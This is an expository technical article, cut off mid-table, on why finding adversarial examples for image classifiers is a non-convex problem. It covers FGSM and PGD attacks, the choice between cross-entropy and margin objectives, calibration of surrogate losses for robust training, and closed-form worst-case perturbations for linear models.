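# Why finding adversarial examples is a non-convex problem, and how model architecture affects it

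## The attacker's problem and the meaning of convexity

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Mądry and Kolter give the usual example in *Adversarial Robustness*. An image classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, but when a faint pattern of noise is added, it labels the photograph "airliner" with 99% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a human. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and produced them for every network they tried.

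A small perturbation needs the right pattern to fool a classifier. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced two classifiers' accuracy to 0% with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

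So an attacker has to solve an optimisation problem, which is to find the change that most worsens the classifier's prediction among all the changes small enough to count. Papers routinely describe this problem as non-convex, often in passing. That description doesn't fully settle how hard the problem is, partly because "non-convex" has a precise meaning that is easy to apply to the wrong function.

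### The classifier, the loss and the budget

A classifier f takes an image, represented as a list x of d numbers, and computes a score for each class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is negative when the classifier gets the input wrong. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The logits also depend on the classifier's weights, θ, which training adjusts, so the full notation is f(x; θ).

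A loss L(f(x; θ), y) measures how badly the classifier does when the true label is y. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. In the pig example, the loss starts at −log 0.91 ≈ 0.09. Once "airliner" has 99% of the probability, at most 1% remains for "pig", so the loss is at least 4.6.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. To say what "small" means one needs a norm, a measure of the size of δ, and two norms dominate the literature:

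- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), is ordinary straight-line distance.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank the same changes very differently. In an image with 10,000 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, and so does shifting only one pixel by 1. In the ℓ∞ norm, the first change has size 0.01 and the second has size 1.

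The perturbation budget ε limits the norm of the perturbation. With ℓ∞, each pixel may change by at most ε in either direction, so the allowed perturbations form a box with sides of length 2ε. With ℓ2, they form a ball of radius ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the choice of ℓ∞ by the precision of digital images. An image file with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes that small. One example in the paper fooled GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with ε = 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest bit of the image encoding.

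With these pieces the attack problem, for the ℓ∞ budget, is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y).

In practice, the altered pixel values must also stay within the valid range. The classifier is already trained, and its weights stay fixed during the attack.

Adversarial training puts this problem inside another one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

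min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer chooses the weights in the outer minimisation. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second, knowing all the weights. If the trainer could find weights that make the inner maximum tiny on some image, no allowed perturbation of that image would fool the classifier.

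Practitioners approximate this with a loop that attacks each image in a batch, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. In a small MNIST example from the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, with ε = 0.1, a conventionally trained network misclassified about 1% of clean test images and 71% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, the same architecture misclassified 2.8% of the attacked images.

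### Convex, concave and neither

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. A disc is convex, but a ring is not. The attacker's box and ball are both convex, so the constraint has the shape that an easy optimisation problem needs. Whether the whole problem is convex then depends on the function being optimised.

A function g is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. In symbols, for any a and b and any t between 0 and 1,

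g((1 − t)a + tb) ≤ (1 − t)g(a) + t·g(b).

The parabola x² is convex, and so is log(1 + eˣ), whose graph looks like a ramp with a rounded bottom. A function is concave if it satisfies the reverse inequality, as −x² and log x do. A straight line is both convex and concave. Many functions, such as sin x over a full wave, are neither, so "non-convex" does not mean "concave".

Convexity matters to optimisers because it makes every local minimum a global one. Suppose a convex function g has a local minimum at a, meaning that no nearby allowed point is lower, but some distant allowed point b is lower. At a fraction t of the way from a to b, the convexity inequality puts the function at or below (1 − t)g(a) + t·g(b), which is less than g(a) for every t above zero. There would then be lower points right beside a, which contradicts the assumption that a is a local minimum. Farina (2024), in *The special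 case of convex functions*, proves the version that algorithms rely on: for a differentiable convex function on a convex set, a point from which no allowed direction leads downhill, to first order, is a global minimum. An algorithm that uses only the local slope can therefore stop at such a point.

Maximising a concave function is the same problem as minimising a convex one with the sign flipped. Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* states that a differentiable concave function of one variable has its global maximum wherever its slope is zero.

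The attacker maximises, and convex functions can be hard to maximise. Take x² on the interval from −1 to 2. Its highest value is 4, at the right-hand end. A search that starts at −0.5 and follows the slope uphill moves left and stops at −1, where the value is 1. This is a local maximum, since no nearby allowed point has a higher value. A search that starts at exactly 0 finds no slope and stays there, at the lowest point of the interval. The problem can be much harder in higher dimensions. A convex function on a box always reaches its maximum at some corner, but the box around an MNIST image, with its 784 pixels, has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

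When a paper calls the attack problem non-convex, this usually means that the loss is not concave as a function of δ. Mądry and colleagues distinguish the two terms, writing of a "non-convex outer minimization" and a "non-concave inner maximization". Looser wording is common even among people who know the difference. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes a standard method as suited to "minimizing (or equivalently, maximizing) a convex function", although minimising a convex function is equivalent to maximising a concave one.

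"Convex" is the right word for an attack when the attacker poses it as a minimisation instead, as Szegedy and colleagues did. They looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the classifier output a chosen wrong label, and they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss measured against the wrong label. They noted that this procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, but that it gives only an approximation for neural networks, which are generally non-convex.

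### Shape in the input and shape in the weights

A trainer adjusts θ in the loss L(f(x + δ; θ), y) while keeping the images fixed, whereas an attacker adjusts δ while keeping θ fixed. They therefore work with different loss landscapes, and knowing the shape of one gives very little information about the shape of the other.

Two toy models illustrate this. In both, the input is a single number x, the true label is +1, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the model's score.

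In the first model the score is s = v·w·x, where v and w are weights. With the input fixed at x = 1, the weight settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same score and the same loss, about 0.31. The loss at their midpoint, (0, 0), is about 0.69. The graph there lies above the line joining the other two points, so the loss is not convex in the weights. With both weights fixed at 1, the loss falls steadily as x grows, so the attacker's problem is trivial even though the trainer's is non-convex. The attacker's best move is to subtract ε from x.

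The second model, with score s = w·sin x, reverses the situation. For any fixed input, the score is linear in w and the loss is convex in w, so training is the easy problem. But for w = 1, the loss as a function of x has a peak at every trough of the sine wave, so an attacker with a large enough budget faces several separate peaks.

The statement that neural networks have non-convex losses usually refers to training, and by itself it is not evidence about the attack. The attacker's unknowns are the pixel values of one image, and the search must stay within a small region around that image. In training, the unknowns are the network's weights, which normally have no such bounds, and a single setting has to work for every image. Both searches can use backpropagation, which can compute the gradient with respect to the input as well as the weights.

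### Two attacks: one step and many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes the cheapest possible route. It replaces the loss around x with a linear approximation: the loss at x, plus the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixels, where g is the gradient with respect to the input. Each pixel contributes to that sum independently of the others. To make the sum as large as possible within the ℓ∞ budget, every pixel should move by the full ε in whichever direction its own gradient points. The algorithm is two lines long:

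1. Compute g, the gradient of L(f(x; θ), y) with respect to x.
2. Set δ = ε·sign(g).

The FGSM perturbation always stays within the budget, and it is the worst allowed perturbation whenever the loss increases with a linear function of the input. Two-class logistic regression meets this condition, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for it. FGSM has no such guarantee for other losses in general. The gradient at x may not describe the loss a distance ε away, so a full-sized step can pass over a peak and end at a lower loss than it started from. FGSM still often succeeds against real networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a type whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples.

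Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The name comes from minimisation; the attacker uses it to go uphill. For the ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from δ = 0, or from a random point in the box.
2. Compute g, the gradient of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) with respect to δ.
3. Add α·sign(g) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project back into the allowed set, which for a box means clipping every entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε.
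5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Optionally, start again elsewhere and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

FGSM is the special case with one step, α = ε and a start at zero perturbation. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4 in total, but the box is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one face cannot reach the opposite one.

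If the loss were concave in δ, the textbook form of PGD, with plain gradient steps of a suitable size, would converge to the worst allowed perturbation. For a general smooth loss, it is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, where no small allowed step increases the loss to first order. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes an idealised PGD with infinitely small steps, which stops where the gradient is zero, or on the surface of the allowed ball where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Either condition can hold at a local maximum or at a saddle point, a flat spot from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The paper adds a push near each saddle, along the direction in which the loss curves upward most. This lets the search escape saddles, but the local maximum it reaches may not be the highest one.

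Any perturbation that either attack finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and if it changes the prediction, it proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. A failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for those inputs. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The network and budget were the same for all three attacks, so the differences between the last three figures come only from how well the attacker searched.

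Certifying robustness requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss rather than a lower bound. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists two ways to get one. The first is to solve the attack problem exactly by combinatorial optimisation, which is extremely slow. The second is to replace it with a convex relaxation, an easier problem whose maximum is provably at least as large as the true one. PGD does neither. It is the default attack because of experimental evidence, chiefly the finding by Mądry and colleagues that runs from many random starting points end at similar losses. They concede that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist.

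## Why counting misclassifications gives a non-convex objective

An attacker has no real interest in cross-entropy. The aim is to change the predicted label, so the literal objective for a perturbation δ is

J(δ) = 1 if the classifier gets x + δ wrong, and J(δ) = 0 if it gets x + δ right.

Robust accuracy is based on the same count of misclassifications. But J is non-convex even for the simplest classifier, which makes it hard to optimise, so nearly every attack optimises a different objective.

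### The step function

Suppose a classifier takes a single number x and predicts +1 when x is above zero and −1 otherwise. The input is x = 1, its true label is +1, and the budget is ε = 2. Then J is 1 for δ between −2 and −1, and 0 for every larger δ.

This function isn't concave. Its values at δ = −2 and δ = 2 are 1 and 0, so the line joining those points has height 0.5 at δ = 0, and J(0) = 0 lies below it. The function isn't convex either, because the line from δ = −2 to δ = 0 has height 0.5 at δ = −1, and J(−1) = 1 lies above it. The same is true with more pixels, because the objective for a two-class linear model has the same step shape along any straight path that crosses the decision boundary.

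The gradient of J is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump. PGD started at δ = 0 therefore computes a gradient of zero and never moves. Random restarts reduce PGD to random guessing, which did badly in the MNIST noise experiment by Szegedy and colleagues.

The difficulty comes from counting errors, not from the model. The inputs that a two-class linear model assigns to the wrong class form a half-space, which is convex, and the model's score falls steadily in one direction towards it. The attacker's problem is easy if they lower the score instead of counting errors. So the non-convexity of the 0–1 objective doesn't show that a network has a complicated loss surface.

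### Three ways to pose the attack

*Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) sets out three formulations that recur in the literature. In the table, g is any function that is low when x + δ has the label the attacker wants, and c is a positive weight. All three may also require valid pixel values, which is a convex constraint.

| Formulation | Objective | Constraint | Where non-convexity can enter |
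|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | maximise L(x + δ) | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | the objective, if L is not concave |
| Minimum distance | minimise ‖δ‖ | the classifier gets x + δ wrong | the feasible set |
| Weighted sum | minimise ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ) | none | the objective, through g |

The minimum-distance form has a convex objective, since every norm is convex. The step function is now in the constraint, which allows only perturbations that cause a misclassification. For a two-class linear model, the set of allowed perturbations is a half-space, so the problem is convex. With more classes, the set is a union of half-spaces, one for each incorrect class, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. For a neural network, the set can have almost any shape and may consist of several separate pieces.

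A minimum-distance solution is more informative than a maximum-loss one. If the nearest error is at distance 0.3, an attack succeeds for every budget of 0.3 or more and for no smaller one. But the solver has to find that error, and the constraint alone gives it no direction to search in. The weighted sum provides a direction by penalizing any perturbation that hasn't changed the label, and the penalty shrinks as the perturbation gets closer to changing it.

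Chan shows that the weighted sum is convex for a two-class linear model if g is the larger of zero and a linear score. The larger of two convex functions is convex, and so is the sum of convex functions, so standard convex solvers apply. Without the cut-off at zero, the problem can have no solution. For example, if the distance is the absolute change |r| of a single pixel with weight w, the attacker would minimise |r| + c·w·r. If c·|w| exceeds 1, this expression falls without limit as r moves in one direction.

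Szegedy and colleagues remark that their weighted sum, with the loss against the target label as g, would be exact for convex losses. To see why, we can plot each perturbation as a point, with its size on one axis and its loss on the other. Minimising the weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the lower left until it last touches the cloud of points, and the weight c sets the line's slope. If the loss is convex, the lower-left edge of the cloud is a convex curve, so each point on the edge has a slope that reaches it. If the loss is non-convex, the edge can have a dent, and no slope reaches the points inside it. The nearest adversarial example may be one of those points.

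Strictly, the remark also assumes that the value of the loss determines the predicted label. Cross-entropy meets this condition with two classes, because the model predicts the target label when its cross-entropy is below log 2, but not with ten, because a target label with probability 0.4 may or may not be the most probable.

### Cross-entropy or the margin

With two classes, replacing the step with cross-entropy or the negative margin does not in principle weaken the attack. If m is the margin, the step is 1 when m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and a margin attack maximises −m. None of these three objectives decreases as m falls, so a perturbation that makes m as small as the budget allows maximises them all. Unlike the step, cross-entropy and −m have a slope that the attacker can follow.

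Cross-entropy and −m also differ in slope. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the margin has magnitude 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at the decision boundary but about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. An attack on a confident classifier can therefore start where cross-entropy is almost as flat as the step function, whereas −m has the same slope everywhere. (A later section covers how often this stalls attacks on real networks.) The problem arises when the attacker maximises the loss on the true label. If the attacker instead minimises the loss on a chosen wrong label, cross-entropy is steep at the start and flattens only after the classifier predicts that label.

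With three or more classes, cross-entropy can also rank perturbations wrongly. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, while a second gives the true class 0.45 and the other two 0.54 and 0.01. Cross-entropy is higher for the first (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second changes the prediction. The logit margins, +0.29 and −0.18, rank them correctly. With K classes, the prediction must be wrong if cross-entropy is above log K and right if it is below log 2, but between those values it can be right or wrong. For ten classes, that range is 0.69 to 2.30.

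A drawback of the margin is that it depends on only two logits at a time, so its gradient jumps whenever the highest-scoring incorrect class changes. An attack may raise one incorrect class's logit for several steps and then have to start on another. Cross-entropy is smooth, and its gradient is spread over all the incorrect classes.

Neither replacement makes the attack objective concave for a neural network, because both are functions of the logits, which are complicated functions of the input.

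### An early comparison of seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested how much the choice of g matters. They used the weighted sum with a chosen target label and combined each of seven versions of g with each of three methods of keeping pixel values valid. For every combination, they attacked 1,000 random instances, searching for the best c in 20 rounds and running 10,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent, in each round. They tested both MNIST and CIFAR10 but reported only the MNIST figures because the objectives ranked in the same order on both.

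The table shows results for four of the seven objectives, with randomly chosen target labels and the same method for handling pixel values as the final ℓ2 attack. The mean perturbation size includes only successful attacks.

| What g measures | Mean ℓ2 size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| Target's shortfall in probability against its best rival | 3.22 | 44% |
| Target's shortfall in probability below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
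| Target's shortfall in logits against its best rival | 3.47 | 100% |

The logit version applies the margin idea to a target label and stays at zero once the target has the highest logit. Carlini and Wagner chose it for their attacks. They call cross-entropy the worst performer, but this is accurate only among the objectives that always succeeded. The objectives built on raw probabilities failed on about half the instances, and their mean size in the second row is small because it covers only the easy cases they solved.

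Carlini and Wagner observe that along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The search therefore can't start moving without an enormous c, on average a million for the objective in the third row. Once the gradient grows, that same c makes the objective outweigh the distance term, and the search moves quickly to any adversarial example it can reach. Carlini and Wagner apply this argument to cross-entropy as well, but it fits only if they measured cross-entropy against the true label. Another of their objectives, built on the logarithm of the target's probability, did almost as well as the logit version (3.58, with 100% success),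 so the logarithm was probably not the problem.

Even the best objective was sensitive to c. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. In theory, a large c should not increase the perturbation. The logit shortfall is zero throughout the target region, so if it grows at least in proportion to the distance from that region, a large enough c makes any shortfall add more to the weighted sum than the shorter distance subtracts. The minimum of the sum is then exactly the nearest adversarial example, with or without a dent. The larger perturbations come from the search, which takes greedy first steps and settles on a worse solution.

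These 2016 results are on small networks, but they mattered at the time because Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### The same replacement in training

A trainer who wants robustness would ideally minimise the worst-case error, the share of examples the model misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. This is a step function of the weights, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change whether any example counts as an error. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) notes that minimising it is NP-hard for most classes of model, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Trainers therefore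 use a surrogate loss here too.

When attacking a two-class classifier, using the surrogate loss doesn't change which perturbation is worst. In training, however, it may change which weights are best, because the same weights are used for every example and the surrogate determines how training trades off worse results on some examples against better results on others.

The theory of this problem mostly concerns two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a score f(x) whose sign gives the prediction. The margin is then y·f(x), and the surrogate is some function φ of the margin. Let η be the probability that the input x carries the label +1, which can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7. A surrogate is *calibrated* for worst-case error if, at each input and for each η, driving the expected surrogate loss to its minimum does the same for the expected worst-case error.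 It is *consistent* if this also holds for averages over the whole dataset, whatever the distribution of the data. "Convex" in these results describes φ as a function of the margin, not the loss as a function of the input or the weights.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that, in ordinary classification, a convex surrogate φ is calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at zero. This condition is easy to meet. The logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is two-class cross-entropy, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) both satisfy it.

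Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for worst-case error over linear models. They assume inputs of length at most 1, a score w·x with no constant term, a weight vector w of length 1, and an ℓ2 budget ε below 1. A perturbation can then shift the score by at most ε, so the worst-case error is 1 whenever the margin is ε or less.

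The proof considers inputs for which both labels are equally likely (η = ½). The expected surrogate loss for a score a is then ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a). If φ is convex, this average is never below φ(0), so a score of zero always attains the minimum. But a score of zero also has the highest expected worst-case error, 1, because an input on the decision boundary is an error under attack whichever label it carries. A score further than ε from zero, in either direction, is right half the time, and an attack cannot change its sign, so its expected worst-case error is ½. For the logistic loss, the expected surrogate loss is 0.693 at a score of 0 and 0.724 at a score of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, choosing the score with the lower surrogate loss therefore doubles the expected worst-case error. For the hinge loss, all scores between −1 and 1 have the same expected surrogate loss, and this tie is enough to make the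 loss uncalibrated.

Some non-convex surrogates avoid this. For an input whose two labels are equally likely, the sigmoid loss shifted by 1, 1/(1 + eᵐ⁻¹), has an expected value of 0.731 at a score of 0 and 0.690 at a score of 1, so minimising it pushes the score away from the boundary. Without the shift, the expected loss is ½ at every score, and the sigmoid isn't calibrated either.

Convex losses can also be calibrated if the data contain no inputs for which the two labels are almost equally likely. Bao and colleagues proved that the hinge loss is calibrated as long as η is always at least some fixed distance from ½. The logistic loss needs |2η − 1| to exceed tanh(ε/2), which for ε = 0.1 rules out values of η between about 0.475 and 0.525. Outside that range, the score that minimises the expected logistic loss is more than ε from zero.

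The paper's MNIST experiment is harder to interpret. With ε = 0.1, linear models trained to tell 0 from 1 had worst-case errors of 1.7% with the shifted sigmoid, 3.4% with a shifted ramp loss (a straight slope cut off at 0 and 1), 8.7% with the hinge loss and 32.1% with the logistic loss. But the ramp and hinge losses tied at 23.3% on 0 against 5, and the sigmoid was worst at 34.0%. People can read nearly every MNIST digit, so inputs whose two labels are about equally likely can hardly explain the logistic loss's results. The experiment also shifted the ramp by 0.5, although the paper's analysis requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1 for calibration when ε = 0.1.

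### Corrections and later results

The current version of the paper is a complete rewrite. The 2020 original defined calibration incorrectly, using the lowest attainable loss over all inputs instead of at the input in question. The theorem on convex surrogates still holds under the corrected definition, but the original's claim that calibration implies consistency does not.

Awasthi and colleagues had refuted that claim by proving a stronger result: over linear models, no continuous function of the margin, convex or not, is consistent for worst-case error on every distribution. This holds even when the surrogate is maximised over all perturbations. They built a distribution in which labels flip more often on one side than the other. The uneven noise leaves the most robust linear classifier unchanged, but minimising any continuous surrogate gives a different classifier. In a simulated example,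 with points on a circle and noisy labels in one quadrant, the best classifier's weights pointed at 45 degrees and its worst-case error was 50.0%. Minimising the hinge, logistic or ramp loss gave weights at 7 or 8 degrees and an error of about 52.6%.

A second simulation had no label noise, and one linear classifier was perfectly robust. The hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses still ended with worst-case errors of 7% to 8%. The ρ-margin loss, which falls linearly from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of ρ, reached zero error when ρ was set slightly above the budget. It succeeded because a linear model could reach the loss's minimum. The model could not reach the ramp loss's minimum because weights of length 1 kept the scores too small. Awasthi and colleagues proved that a calibrated surrogate is consistent when zero worst-case error is attainable and the model class can also reach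 the surrogate's own minimum.

They also showed that the worst-case convex losses used in adversarial training are not calibrated for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output max(0, z)). *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) showed that ordinary convex losses fail even under a weaker definition of calibration. It covers linear models, neural networks and the class of all measurable functions, which in practice means any function.

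Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, objected to how the earlier papers treat ties. Those papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels, whereas the classical theory assigns zero to one of the classes. Under the classical convention, a model that outputs zero everywhere is a constant classifier, with an error of ½ when the labels are coin flips. The negative result still holds. Scores can shrink towards zero while being positive at some points near x and negative at others, so an attacker can always find a point where the score has the wrong sign.

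In 2024, Frank and Niles-Weed showed that when the model can be any measurable function, a surrogate φ is consistent for worst-case error if and only if ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) is below φ(0) for some score a. The ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid meet this condition, but no convex loss does. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for linear models, because a restricted class may be unable to produce the scores needed to minimize the surrogate.

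How much the failure of convex losses matters depends on the data. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes the standard counterexample as atypical. In it, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, and the model gives a tiny positive score everywhere except at the centre, where it gives a tiny negative one. An attacker can move any input onto the centre or off it, and so can cause an error on every input. For data with a probability density, a convex loss fails only if every optimal attack leaves a positive share of the attacked inputs equally likely to belong to either class. Clean labels don't rule this out, because an attack may move examples from different classes onto the same point.

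Frank also shows that, for a consistent surrogate, the excess worst-case error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. The constant is about 4.3 for the sigmoid shifted by 1, so a model within 0.01 of the lowest possible surrogate loss is within about 4.3 percentage points of the lowest possible worst-case error. There is also a bound for convex losses, but it depends on the data distribution. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) finds a similar difference between losses for restricted model classes. Under mild assumptions, the worst-case versions of convex and sigmoid losses have no useful bound of this kind, while the worst-case ρ-margin loss has one for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer.

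## Linear models: which parts of the problem become easy

For a two-class linear model, an attacker can write down the worst perturbation without searching for it. With three or more classes, the loss can have local maxima even though every logit is a linear function of the input, but a slightly different method still finds the worst perturbation exactly. Training a linear model for robustness is also a convex problem under the usual losses. Finding the weights with the fewest worst-case errors remains hard when some of the labels are wrong.

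### The worst perturbation for two classes

A two-class linear model has the score w·x + b, so the margin for an input with label y is y(w·x + b). A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), which depends on neither x nor b, so the attacker only has to make y(w·δ) as negative as the budget allows. Meyer (2017), in *Notes on Maximization of Inner Products over Norm Balls*, works out how to do this for three norms:

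- With an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation is the one FGSM finds: δᵢ = −y·ε·sign(wᵢ). The margin falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is ε‖w‖₁.
- With an ℓ2 budget, the perturbation should point straight against the weights: δ = −y·ε·w/‖w‖₂. The margin falls by ε‖w‖₂.
- With an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the whole budget should go on the pixel with the largest weight. The margin falls by ε·max |wᵢ|, which is ε‖w‖∞.

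In each case the margin falls by ε times some norm of w, called the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the worst-case margin is

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q·‖δ‖_p, to show that no allowed perturbation can lower the margin further. It also needs a perturbation that reaches this limit, which *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) gives for p ≥ 2. The size of that perturbation's i-th entry is proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1.

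For w = (3, −1, 2), b = −0.5, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and y = +1, the score is 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.0, which is also the margin because y = +1. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of w gives the perturbation budget at which the worst-case margin reaches zero.

| Budget | Dual norm of w | Margin reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | ε = 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| ℓ2 | √14 ≈ 3.74 | ε ≈ 0.267 |
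| ℓ1 | 3 | ε = 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |

Any ℓ∞ budget above 1/6 is therefore enough to flip the label. With ε = 0.2, the worst perturbation is (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2). The new input is (0.3, 0.4, −0.1) and its score is −0.2, which matches 1.0 − 0.2 × 6.

The third entry of that input would be invalid if pixels had to stay between 0 and 1. The method still works for an ℓ∞ budget, because each pixel still has its own interval and the attacker still pushes it to one end. The third pixel can fall by only 0.1, so the label flips above ε = 0.2 instead of above 1/6. With an ℓ2 budget, the simple formula no longer works under these extra limits, but the attacker is still minimising a linear function over a convex set.

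The ℓ∞ formula also explains why imperceptible changes can be damaging. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the input has n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by εmn. This drop grows with the number of pixels (as long as the weights don't shrink to compensate), even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise is much weaker because most of its effects cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically changes by about ε‖w‖₂. For 784 weights of equal magnitude, the worst perturbation changes it 28 times as much.

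The effect is large on real images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked with ε = 0.25. Its loss surface is about as simple as one can be, so a model can be vulnerable to attack without a complicated loss surface.

### A convex loss that is easy to maximise

The logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is convex in the margin m, and the margin is linear in δ, so the loss is convex in δ. The attacker maximises this loss, and maximising a convex function is formally a non-convex problem.

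The attack is still easy, because the loss depends on δ only through the margin and always rises as the margin falls. The attacker can therefore minimise the margin instead. The margin is linear in δ, so minimising it over a box or a ball is a convex problem.

Every local maximum of the logistic loss over the allowed perturbations is also a global maximum. The gradient of the loss with respect to δ is −y·w times the positive number 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin, so it has the same direction everywhere. If PGD stops at a point where no small allowed step raises the loss to first order, then no small allowed step lowers the margin. Because the margin is linear and the allowed set is convex, no large allowed step lowers it either, so the point is a global maximum.

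This last argument fails for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). The loss is flat wherever the margin m exceeds 1, so a gradient attack can't leave that region. The closed form still gives a worst perturbation, because the loss never increases with the margin. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, prove that it is optimal for both the logistic and hinge losses under any norm.

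Raising b in the example from −0.5 to 0.5 makes the margin 2.0. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the worst-case margin is 2.0 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.4, so an adversarial example exists. But the loss and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, so PGD started there does not move. It can move only if it starts at a point where the margin is below 1, which is true of about 14% of the box.

A few random restarts would probably solve this three-pixel problem, but they would be nearly useless with hundreds of pixels. A start drawn uniformly from the box typically shifts the margin by ε‖w‖₂/√3. For 784 equal weights, that is nearly 50 times smaller than the worst perturbation's shift. Directly lowering the margin avoids this difficulty, as it did for the step function.

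### Three classes and two local maxima

With more than two classes, a linear model has a weight vector and a constant for each class, and the loss depends on several linear functions of δ at once. Suppose there is a single pixel with |δ| ≤ 1. The true class has logit 0, class A has logit 3δ − 1, and class B has logit −2δ − 2.5. The cross-entropy is

log(1 + e^(3δ−1) + e^(−2δ−2.5)).

| δ | Logit of A | Logit of B | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
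|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −0.5 | 0.49 | correct |
| −0.38 | −2.14 | −1.74 | 0.26 | correct |
| 0 | −1 | −2.5 | 0.37 | correct |
| +1 | 2 | −4.5 | 2.13 | wrong (A) |

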